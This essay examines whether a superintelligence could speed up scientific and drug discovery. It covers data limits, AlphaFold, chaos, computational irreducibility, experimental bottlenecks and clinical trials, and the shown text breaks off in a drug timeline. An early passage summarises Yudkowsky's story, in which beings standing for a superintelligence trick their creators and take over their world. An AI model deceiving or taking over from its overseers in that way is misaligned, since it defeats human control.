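The best-known argument that people underestimate what a reasoner could do with little data is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, at one bit per second. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half later.

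After years of study, people have two leading theories. One is that the message is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Ten years later a second message arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading versions of the other. Over millennia, people work out much of the senders' physics and realize that the senders aren't very bright. They persuade the senders to let them onto their internet, read their physics papers and trick someone into mixing vials that produce tiny machines. The takeover takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the senders.

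The humans in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the slow-witted senders stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple.

Yudkowsky accepts the rules behind the drug-target calculation: one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with the answer provides no information about it. He objects when people hear that there is a limit and assume it must be close to what humans achieve. He points out that a supernova's power is also limited, but is still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone from it.

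That is right, but the argument still depends on whether the data contain the answer. In the story they do, because the senders are trying to teach. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that a video of an apple doesn't contain the answer. Two apples half a metre apart, titotal explains, attract each other with a force billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. No webcam could detect that force. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out the wind.

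More footage wouldn't help much either. Once the first 20 frames have shown that the apple accelerates steadily, frame 21 adds almost nothing. The essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are also actually computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

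In the comments, a defender of Yudkowsky replies that the apple's fall fits both theories equally well, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler, and that a superintelligence might find Einstein's equations at least as simple as Newton's. In titotal's view, Newton's law is much simpler, and a constant downward pull is simpler than either. The defender has a point, because Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, and a mind that has explored enough mathematics may well do that. But it would still have to work out which hypothesis is right, just as researchers with the right drug target among their 1,000 candidates still have to work out which one it is.

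Appeals to simplicity are also much weaker in biology. The basic laws of physics fit on a page, so a reasoner might guess them. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and their order came from a long series of evolutionary accidents. Nobody could deduce that order from the laws of physics, so researchers had to sequence DNA to learn it.

The other doubtful premise is unlimited thinking. Yudkowsky's benchmark for efficient use of data is Solomonoff induction. Like AIXI, it weighs every computable hypothesis and needs infinite computing power. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to using its data that well. The story is therefore a good argument that much better than human performance is possible, but it is no reason to think a real machine could reach the theoretical limit.

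Early discovery programs offer some evidence that better reasoning can make up for missing data. One program, built at Cornell University, worked out laws of motion from measurements of swinging pendulums. The discussion *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* argues that if such programs beat people by orders of magnitude at simple discoveries, we should think it more likely that a superintelligence could make hard ones. This is reasonable, but the Cornell researchers chose the pendulums and tracked their motion precisely, so the program had the data it needed.

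New data matter a great deal even in Yudkowsky's story. A civilization of brilliant people couldn't choose between two theories in ten years, and then 128 new bits were enough. Their final success depends on the senders' physics papers and laboratories. The story supports the claim that a better reasoner learns more from each experiment, but not the claim that a good enough reasoner can do without experiments.

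### The archive behind AlphaFold

AlphaFold, the most famous success of AI in biology, depended on decades of other people's experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971, scientists have deposited the shapes they find in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It opened with seven structures and held about 170,000 by the time Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The archive's American managers estimate that redoing one structure would cost about $100,000, which comes to about $17 billion for all of them.

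In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a blind test in which competitors predict protein structures that scientists have found but not yet published. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 angstroms for the next best entry.

The other competitors had access to the same public archive, so better methods and more computing explain most of that gap. AlphaFold also learns a lot from data collected for purposes other than finding structures. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes along with a mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species gives clues to its shape. A better reasoner might find this sort of hidden evidence. But this evidence can also be scarce, and AlphaFold becomes much less accurate when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

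AlphaFold may not have needed the whole archive of protein structures. Researchers who rebuilt it as an open program called OpenFold trained one copy on about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number, and it was nearly as accurate as the full version. But AlphaFold's designers had the whole archive when they were finding out which designs worked well.

In principle, a powerful enough computer could have replaced the archive of measured protein structures, because a protein's sequence and the laws of physics largely determine its shape. In 2011 Anton, a supercomputer built to simulate the motion of atoms, folded 12 small proteins. Computation could make up for missing measurements in those cases because the relevant laws were already known. Most proteins are too large and fold too slowly for such simulations to be practical.

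### Predicting how cells respond

AI has been much less successful at predicting how a cell will respond when someone switches one of its genes on or off. Good predictions would greatly help researchers choose drug targets, since many drugs work by blocking the protein that a gene produces.

Several research groups have trained large models on measurements of millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn how cells work in general. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such models and two other deep-learning models with very simple methods that one would not expect to work well.

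The first test used data from an experiment in which scientists increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all 100 single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. The simple baseline added the effects of the two single genes. If one gene raises a reading by 2 units and the other lowers it by 1, the baseline predicts a rise of 1. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which used no data on pairs.

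Biologists are most interested in the gene pairs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, because these show that the genes affect each other. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions in the data. No model was better at identifying them than a method that always predicts no change.

The second test covered changes to genes that hadn't been changed in the models' training data. None of the models consistently beat a method that always predicts the average response in that data. Some models' predictions for most genes also stayed the same regardless of which gene had been changed.

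The researchers then gave a simple linear model different kinds of extra data. What the large models had learned from atlases, which mostly record undisturbed cells, helped only slightly. Data from experiments that changed genes in a different type of cell helped much more, and the linear model that used them was the only method that consistently beat the rest. An atlas may show that two genes are active together in millions of cells without revealing whether one controls the other, so a model can have an enormous amount of data and still lack the kind it needs.

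Other comparisons gave mostly similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). In *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as three leading methods. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result on four datasets for the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

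However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that several more recent benchmarks use measures on which the large models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". All of these models are also specialised. A general reasoner that had read the literature on each gene might make better predictions, but for many genes that literature is small.

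Plesa argues that researchers can't supply the missing data by collecting more of the same kind, because no existing instrument can make the key measurements. Biologists want to follow thousands of variables in one living cell from second to second. They can make three or four proteins glow and watch them in a living cell, or they can read the activity of thousands of genes by breaking the cell open and waiting days for the result. To study change over time, they kill a new batch of cells at each stage and average the results, which may not match how any single cell changed.

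Plesa uses nerve cells to show what the right instrument makes possible. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how nerve cells produce electrical signals, using a device called a voltage clamp that measures the voltage across a living cell's membrane and holds it at a chosen level. Their four equations still predict nerve impulses. Hodgkin and Huxley were brilliant, but it is hard to see how they could have found the equations without the clamp. Whether a superintelligence could invent a similar device for the rest of the cell is a separate question.

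### An enzyme hidden in a database

Anthropic's discovery of an enzyme system in September 2026 shows both how much a reasoner can find in existing data and the limits of what it can find there. No one had noticed the system, although the data were already in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why the repeat arrays were easy to miss. Biologists usually search sequence databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance, so the programs overlook oddities that no one anticipated. A human expert might spot one, but experts can't read billions of sequences.

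The team asked Claude to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, and filed 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came from a side path, when one agent was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent counted the repeats and looked for similar ones in known systems and published papers.

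The system, called ART, comes from viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, in which a similar row stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

Finding out what ART does takes laboratory work, and Torres (2026) notes in *No. 027* that human scientists have done all of it so far. They found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. According to Constantin, they haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. Anthropic says the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. The sequence therefore suggests several functions without showing which is right.

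The history of CRISPR suggests that better reasoning can speed up a discovery but may not make up for missing data. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987 and couldn't explain them. In 2005 three groups found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and some of the researchers suggested that bacteria use it as a defence. They worked this out largely by comparing sequences, which was possible only because other scientists had already sequenced those viruses. In 2007 an experiment showed that bacteria became resistant to a virus when they gained a matching piece of its DNA. An AI with the databases of 2005 might have reached the right hypothesis in an afternoon, but with those of 1987 it would have had almost no viral DNA to compare.

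## Are some problems too hard to compute, however intelligent the solver?

Some exact calculations are out of reach for any solver, however intelligent. But scientists often don't need the exact answer, so these limits rule out fewer discoveries than they seem to.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to illustrate how much room there is to improve on human play. There is no room in noughts and crosses and plenty in chess. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times, so even a superintelligence would soon reach a limit. A scientific problem could resemble any of these games.

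### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially in predictions of its future. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that this limits what any intelligence can predict. The superintelligence they imagine has unlimited memory and computing power, but it must obey the laws of physics, so it can't measure anything perfectly.

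Suppose a forecast starts with an error of e₀, the error doubles every T days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. Then:

days of useful forecast = T × log₂(E ÷ e₀)

If errors double every T days, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends a forecast by T × log₂(1,000) days. For a doubling time of two days, that is 2 × 9.97, or about 20 more days. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones.

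*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a frictionless ball bouncing between three round posts. In its example, each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five, so an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, enough for a ball aimed at the centre of a post to miss it. The uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics limits how precisely any intelligence could predict the ball's path, and a rough estimate of that limit is a little over 20 bounces. The essay puts it at 12, but the principle allows much finer precision than an atom's width for an object as heavy as a pinball. The extra precision adds few bounces because each one requires five times more.

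The weather may be even less predictable than the formula implies. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains a result that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in detail buys less time than the one before. Palmer gives the example of a model that forecasts seven days ahead. Halving the size of its grid squares adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and so on:

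7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

No amount of detail would extend that forecast past two weeks. Mathematicians haven't proved that the equations of fluid flow behave this way, but simulations suggest that they do. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, reduced the uncertainty in a forecast's starting conditions in steps, down to a thousandth of today's level. In their physics-based model, the energy of the errors, which depends on the square of their size, normally doubles about once a day, so the errors themselves double about every two days, as in the example above. The first tenfold improvement lengthened the forecast steadily. After that the gains shrank, and the forecast levelled off at 12 to 13 days instead of gaining the 20 days that a constant doubling time would give.

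Results from several AI weather models instead implied that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Other models did show a limit, but it came from rounding errors in their calculations. Selz and Craig blame the training data. Its errors are about 1,000 times larger than the smallest ones they tested, so it contained no examples of how tiny errors grow.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) produced skilful forecasts beyond two weeks, but only in hindsight. They adjusted the starting states of 732 forecasts for 2020 by GraphCast, an AI weather model, until each forecast came closer to the weather that followed. The average error after ten days fell by 86%. When they adjusted some of the starting states to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept a little skill until day 33. Forecasters can't use this method, because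 it requires the weather they are trying to predict. The adjustments may also partly correct GraphCast's own flaws, since the same starting states cut errors by at most 21% in another AI model. Still, the results are a reason not to treat the two-week limit as settled.

Chaos limits predictions of exactly what will happen, but averages often remain predictable. An office contains roughly 10²⁷ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) points out that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's air pressure is still easy to predict. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that some of the brain's activity is unpredictable less than a second ahead. But researchers developing a drug for Alzheimer's need to predict whether fewer cells will die over several years, not a patient's next thought. Heninger and Johnson warn that averages can also be unpredictable if a system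 switches erratically between different kinds of behaviour.

### Processes with no shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (2024) asks whether AI could solve every remaining question in science and answers "inevitably and firmly no". Unlike the argument from chaos, his applies even to a solver that knows the starting state and the rules perfectly.

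Some processes have a shortcut. Dividing 1,000,000 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1, so a million days from now it will be the weekday after today's, and nobody has to count the days to find that out. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps.

He illustrates this with cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Some rules quickly produce plain stripes, while others produce patterns that look random however long they run.

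Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples of one automaton and had it continue new examples. It got the simple parts right but the complicated parts only vaguely right. This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because the network had only about 800,000 parameters, and Wolfram says he wouldn't be surprised if better methods did much better. His general claim rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that all processes above a very low threshold are equally sophisticated as computations, so no mind can systematically predict their outcomes faster than they unfold. In *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View*, he acknowledges that the principle "might not be true".

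Even if irreducibility is real, it matters only when the steps take a lot of computation. An ordinary computer can run a small automaton for a million steps almost instantly, so the lack of a shortcut hardly matters. Simulating every atom in a human cell for a day would be hopeless without a shortcut.

Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning aspects of its behaviour that take much less work to predict. He thinks science consists largely of finding these pockets, and that AI could find ones people have missed.

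In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2003), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such pockets by blurring the details. For rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, they grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three were black. The groups then follow a very simple rule under which black regions shrink from both ends until they vanish. They found a way to blur 240 of the 256 rules.

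They couldn't necessarily predict anything useful about all 240. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 they knew to be provably irreducible, and the simple prediction they found for it is trivial: one particular pattern of five cells never appears after the first step. A pocket helps a scientist only if it contains the answer to their question, and Wolfram's argument doesn't guarantee that it will.

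### Hard in the worst case

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem both exactly and quickly.

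The best-known example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need almost two years to check them all. With 25 cities it would need nearly ten million years.

In practice people solve much bigger cases. By ruling out huge groups of routes at once, researchers have found the provably shortest tour of one set of 85,900 points. A fast method also exists that always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through another city never shortens a journey. Both results are compatible with NP-hardness, because it concerns exact answers to all possible cases as they grow without limit. It doesn't show that any particular case is hard.

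Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models where each amino acid sits on a grid point. Yet AlphaFold, which learned from decades of measured structures, predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well.

Natural proteins are probably unusually easy cases of the folding problem. A cell can't solve NP-hard problems quickly, but many of its proteins fold within seconds. Chains that fold unreliably are usually useless or harmful, so evolution tends to eliminate them. The exceptions include prions, proteins that can settle into the wrong shape and cause disease. Wolfram notes that AI predictions are often much less accurate for proteins with complicated shapes, and he doubts that they would predict surprising behavior in random chains. A superintelligence might therefore be unable to predict the shapes of some chains but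 still predict the shapes of almost all proteins that matter in medicine.

### The cost of exact chemistry

The behaviour of any molecule follows from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. The equation is hard to solve exactly because the electrons all affect one another, so a solver can't treat them separately. If a computer represents space by a grid with K points in each direction, describing N electrons takes about K^(3N) numbers.

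Storing the wavefunction of one electron on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 1,000 numbers, and storing that of two electrons takes a million. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons and would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Better reasoning would not make it possible to store them all.

Physicists use approximations instead. The computational physicist titotal, who denied that a video of an apple could reveal general relativity, compares two common ones. Computing time rises with the cube of the number of electrons for LDA, the faster method, and with the fourth power for GW, the more accurate one. The times below assume a supercomputer that does the smallest LDA calculation in a minute.

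| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW isn't very accurate. titotal looks at the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which helps determine the colour of an LED. GW's estimate was 8% off for diamond and 11% off for zinc oxide.

Some of titotal's readers replied that a superintelligence would find better approximations, as AlphaFold did for proteins. titotal accepts that this is possible but sees no reason to count on it. AlphaFold learned from measured structures, whereas AI models in this field often learn from approximate calculations and so reproduce their errors. There must be some limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a practical amount of time, so titotal's argument is a good answer to anyone who is sure that a superintelligence could calculate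 whatever it liked. But nobody knows how far today's methods are from that limit.

Quantum computers might help, because their states are as complicated as those of molecules. About 280 ideal quantum bits could represent the 28 electrons in the salt example. The quantum computer would still have to find the right state, which can be hard in the worst case.

Rough calculations are often good enough. titotal describes how researchers screen thousands of possible materials by discarding 90% of them with a simulation that needs little computation, narrowing down the rest with a better one, and testing the last few in a laboratory.

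### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem about searching a finite set of candidates, each with one of a finite set of possible scores. Any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well after the same number of tests, on average over every possible way of assigning scores to the candidates, with each way weighted equally. This seems to imply that intelligence gives no advantage in such a search.

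Suppose three drugs each either work or don't, which makes eight possible worlds. A scientist who can test two of the drugs will find a working one in six of those worlds, or 75%. This is true whichever two the scientist picks, and whether or not the first result influences the second choice.

But the real world isn't a uniform sample of all possible worlds. Suppose earlier research has shown that drug 3 always works if drug 1 fails, which leaves only six possible worlds. Testing drugs 1 and 3 succeeds in all six, while testing drugs 1 and 2 succeeds in five. So a reasoner that understands the research will do better than one that doesn't.

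In almost all the worlds covered by the theorem, scores follow no pattern, so two nearly identical molecules would be no more alike in their effects than any other two. Chemists improve drugs by making small changes to promising molecules, which would be pointless in such a world. The theorem therefore has little bearing on real chemistry, but it does show that no method can succeed without assumptions that fit the problem. Wolfram makes a related point with small neural networks that he trained on part of a wave. They reproduced that part well but continued it wrongly, in a shape that depended on how he had built the network.

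LeCun and his co-authors cite the theorem in favour of specialised systems, but a general system can also choose its assumptions to suit the problem. To do so, it needs evidence about the problem. If the right answer follows no pattern, as with a randomly generated password, even a superintelligence can only try the possibilities one by one.

### Reaching the goal another way

These results don't rule out reaching the same goal another way. The essay on pinball acknowledges that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. According to critics of the essay, the best players can go for days without losing a ball, although nobody can predict 20 bounces.

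One of these critics argues that fast corrections can replace long forecasts. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems hold it in place. Even a crude controller can work if it is quick enough. For example, an upside-down pendulum normally falls over, but it stays up without any prediction if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

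Errors that double every two days grow by about 41% a day. If a controller removes half of the error each day, the error after each correction is 1.41 × 0.5, or about 71%, of what it was the day before. The error keeps shrinking, even though nobody could forecast the system a month ahead. A controller that acted only once every two weeks would face errors that had grown 128-fold, and would have to remove more than 99% of the error each time to stop it from growing.

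AI Impacts adds that the corrections must be of the same kind as the disturbances. If the random motion of atoms inside a brain affects what a person does, controlling that person completely would take atom-sized corrections inside the brain. Weather is easier to influence because people can seed clouds, but they would have to make new adjustments every day.

Medicine already uses this approach for diabetes. Nobody can predict a patient's blood sugar a week ahead, but an automated pump can measure it every few minutes and adjust the insulin. Alzheimer's is much harder to control this way. Doctors may wait months or years to see whether a treatment has helped, and they can't bring dead brain cells back.

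A solver can also avoid a hard calculation by choosing an easier problem. Someone designing a new protein can pick a chain that folds predictably, without having to predict how every chain folds. This works when many different answers would be good enough, but not when the question is fixed, such as whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year.

titotal objects that people can defend any claim about superintelligence by saying that it would think of another way. That is a fair complaint when nobody can say what the other way might be. For many problems in chemistry and biology, though, there is an obvious one, which is to make the molecule and measure what it does. The molecule obeys the Schrödinger equation without anyone having to solve it, but somebody has to run the experiment.

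## How much do experiments and clinical trials limit what a better reasoner can achieve?

Experiments and trials often add years before a better reasoner's ideas become proven treatments. They limit the eventual number of treatments less, because a better reasoner wastes fewer trials on ideas that fail.

### Where scientists say the delays are

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, drew on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

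About 44% of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages, such as physical experiments, in the past two years, and about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The survey also records what scientists believe is slowing them down, which may differ from the delays they would find if they timed their work.

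Laboratory work explains only part of the 44%. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

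The study didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. If so, good ideas are waiting for laboratory time. But a backlog would also grow if AI made it easy to produce plausible ideas that aren't worth testing.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examines 207,000 research sessions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks where AI should in theory help least, which includes most physical work. In the study's economic model, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, the model's output in those fields would rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. The study presents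 these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a drug takes three years to design and seven years to test in people. If an AI designs it instantly, the project takes seven years instead of ten, making it about 1.43 times as fast. If the AI instead makes design ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 years, so any further improvement in design speed can save less than four months.

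The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the original time that the AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster it makes that share. In the drug example, f is 0.3. In mathematics, f can be close to 1 because computers can do the searching, working and checking, as *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out.

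Developing a drug takes roughly ten years, including trials, so even if AI cut the design stage to a week, patients would still wait most of the decade. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote Demis Hassabis as saying that it takes ten years and billions of dollars "to design just one drug", and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. The ten years he attributes to design is roughly the time for the whole process.

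The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a model of the whole economy on the same idea. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tasks are "weak links", meaning that the scarcest one constrains total output. For two equally important tasks, the model's formula is:

Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- Y is total output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the output of each task.
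- σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite.

If σ is one half, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂, which matches the earlier drug example. If a team takes three years to design a drug and seven to test it, Y₁ is 1/3 of a drug per year, Y₂ is 1/7, and Y is 1/10. If design took no time, Y would rise only to 1/7.

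In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Agrawal and colleagues report Jones's estimate that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which makes up about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. The formula gives the same answer when σ is one half, since 1 ÷ (1 − ⅓) = 1.5.

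Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding back output. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will happen much sooner, and predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040. That dispute is reasonable for tasks that robots might do faster than people, but it matters less for a clinical trial, where much of the waiting is for a patient's body to respond, which robots wouldn't speed up.

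### Time adds, but odds multiply

Agrawal and colleagues use a different formula for science, which multiplies a team's productivity at four stages: choosing questions, generating ideas, producing designs and testing them. In this formula, doubling productivity at any one stage doubles the total, so improving a single stage can raise the total without limit.

Both formulas can be right because they describe different effects of AI. The total time is the sum of the time each stage takes, so speeding up one stage can save no more than the time that stage takes. But if AI makes each candidate twice as likely to work, every year of testing becomes twice as productive.

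Suppose that 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed, so that an average of ten drugs enter trials for each approval. If an AI chose better candidates and doubled the success rate to 20%, the average would fall to five. The table applies these rates to the drug that takes three years to design and seven to test, and assumes that failures take as long as successes. A "candidate-year" is one year of work on one candidate.

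| Change | Years until a successful drug is approved | Candidate-years per approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 |
| Instant design | 7 | 70 |
| Success rate doubles to 20% | 10 | 50 |
| Both | 7 | 35 |

Doubling the success rate saves more work than designing drugs instantly does, but it doesn't get any particular drug to patients sooner. In practice, companies stop most failures early, so the totals are smaller and doubling the success rate doesn't quite halve the work.

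Companies can also test many drugs at once, so although a seven-year trial delays each drug by seven years, it doesn't hold up the others. The number of drugs they can test at once depends on money and willing patients, and they would soon run short of both if an AI proposed a thousand good drugs.

### What Amodei thinks limits intelligence

Amodei accepts that bottlenecks matter. *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that can limit how much good extra intelligence does:

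- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and people take time to react.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints, including laws, trial requirements and reluctance to change their habits.
- The laws of physics forbid some things outright.

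Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time and considers only the laws of physics completely fixed. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. It might also help governments improve the trial system.

He also argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the progress in biology. Most are tools that help with many problems, such as gene editing with CRISPR. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and points to how long scientists knew about CRISPR before anyone used it to edit genes. That delay is some evidence of a shortage of insight, but part of it was spent waiting for data, since nobody could explain CRISPR's repeats until others had sequenced the matching viruses.

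Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years is hard to reconcile with seven-year trials. Over a century of medicine, many treatments built on what doctors learned from earlier ones. Ten years is too short to run two seven-year trials one after the other. The forecast therefore requires either much shorter trials or progress mostly from discoveries that don't depend on one another's trial results.

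### Teslo and the falling return on drug research

Teslo doubts that intelligence will overcome the constraints people impose, and compares medicine with housing: builders have known how to build better homes for decades, yet homes cost more than ever because political will is lacking. Someone from an AI company replied over dinner that AI would soon be persuasive enough to overcome political obstacles too. That reply assumes that politicians and voters would let a machine persuade them to relax the rules on testing medicines.

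Teslo's main historical evidence is Eroom's law, the decline in the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) showed that the number approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars halved about every nine years from 1950, even though scientists learned to read DNA and to test enormous numbers of compounds over the same decades.

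Teslo argues that the number should have risen if better science were enough. Its decline is good evidence against a simple link between scientific knowledge and new medicines. It doesn't show that knowledge made no difference, because drug development was also getting harder. Scannell and colleagues point out that each new drug has to compete with all the good ones already on the market, many of them now cheap, and that regulators have become more cautious. Without better tools, the decline might have been steeper.

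The decline eased during the 2010s, which Teslo attributes to two changes. Companies became better at predicting which drugs would work in people, partly by using genetics, and they moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often require less evidence because patients have few alternatives. The first change supports the hope that better reasoning will help, and the second supports Teslo's view that the burden of proof determines the pace of drug development.

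The case of a baby known as KJ shows how much rules and costs can matter. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated his life-threatening genetic disorder with a gene-editing therapy that scientists had designed for him alone in about six months. Nobody ran a seven-year trial, because he was the only patient and might have died waiting. The scientists know how to make similar therapies for other children, but Teslo reports that manufacturing costs, driven partly by regulation, make them hard to produce.

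Teslo also points to China, where faster trials have helped the industry grow. More than half of big Western drug companies' licensing deals are now with Chinese companies, compared with none a decade ago. Many other things changed in China over that decade, so this growth can't show how much faster trials contributed. But China's example suggests that trials are slow partly by choice.

### Rentosertib from 2019 to 2030

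Rentosertib is one of the best tests of how AI affects how long drug development takes. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Insilico starts looking for a target |
| Early 2021 | It chooses the molecule to develop |
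| Early 2022 | Phase 1 begins, testing safety in healthy volunteers |
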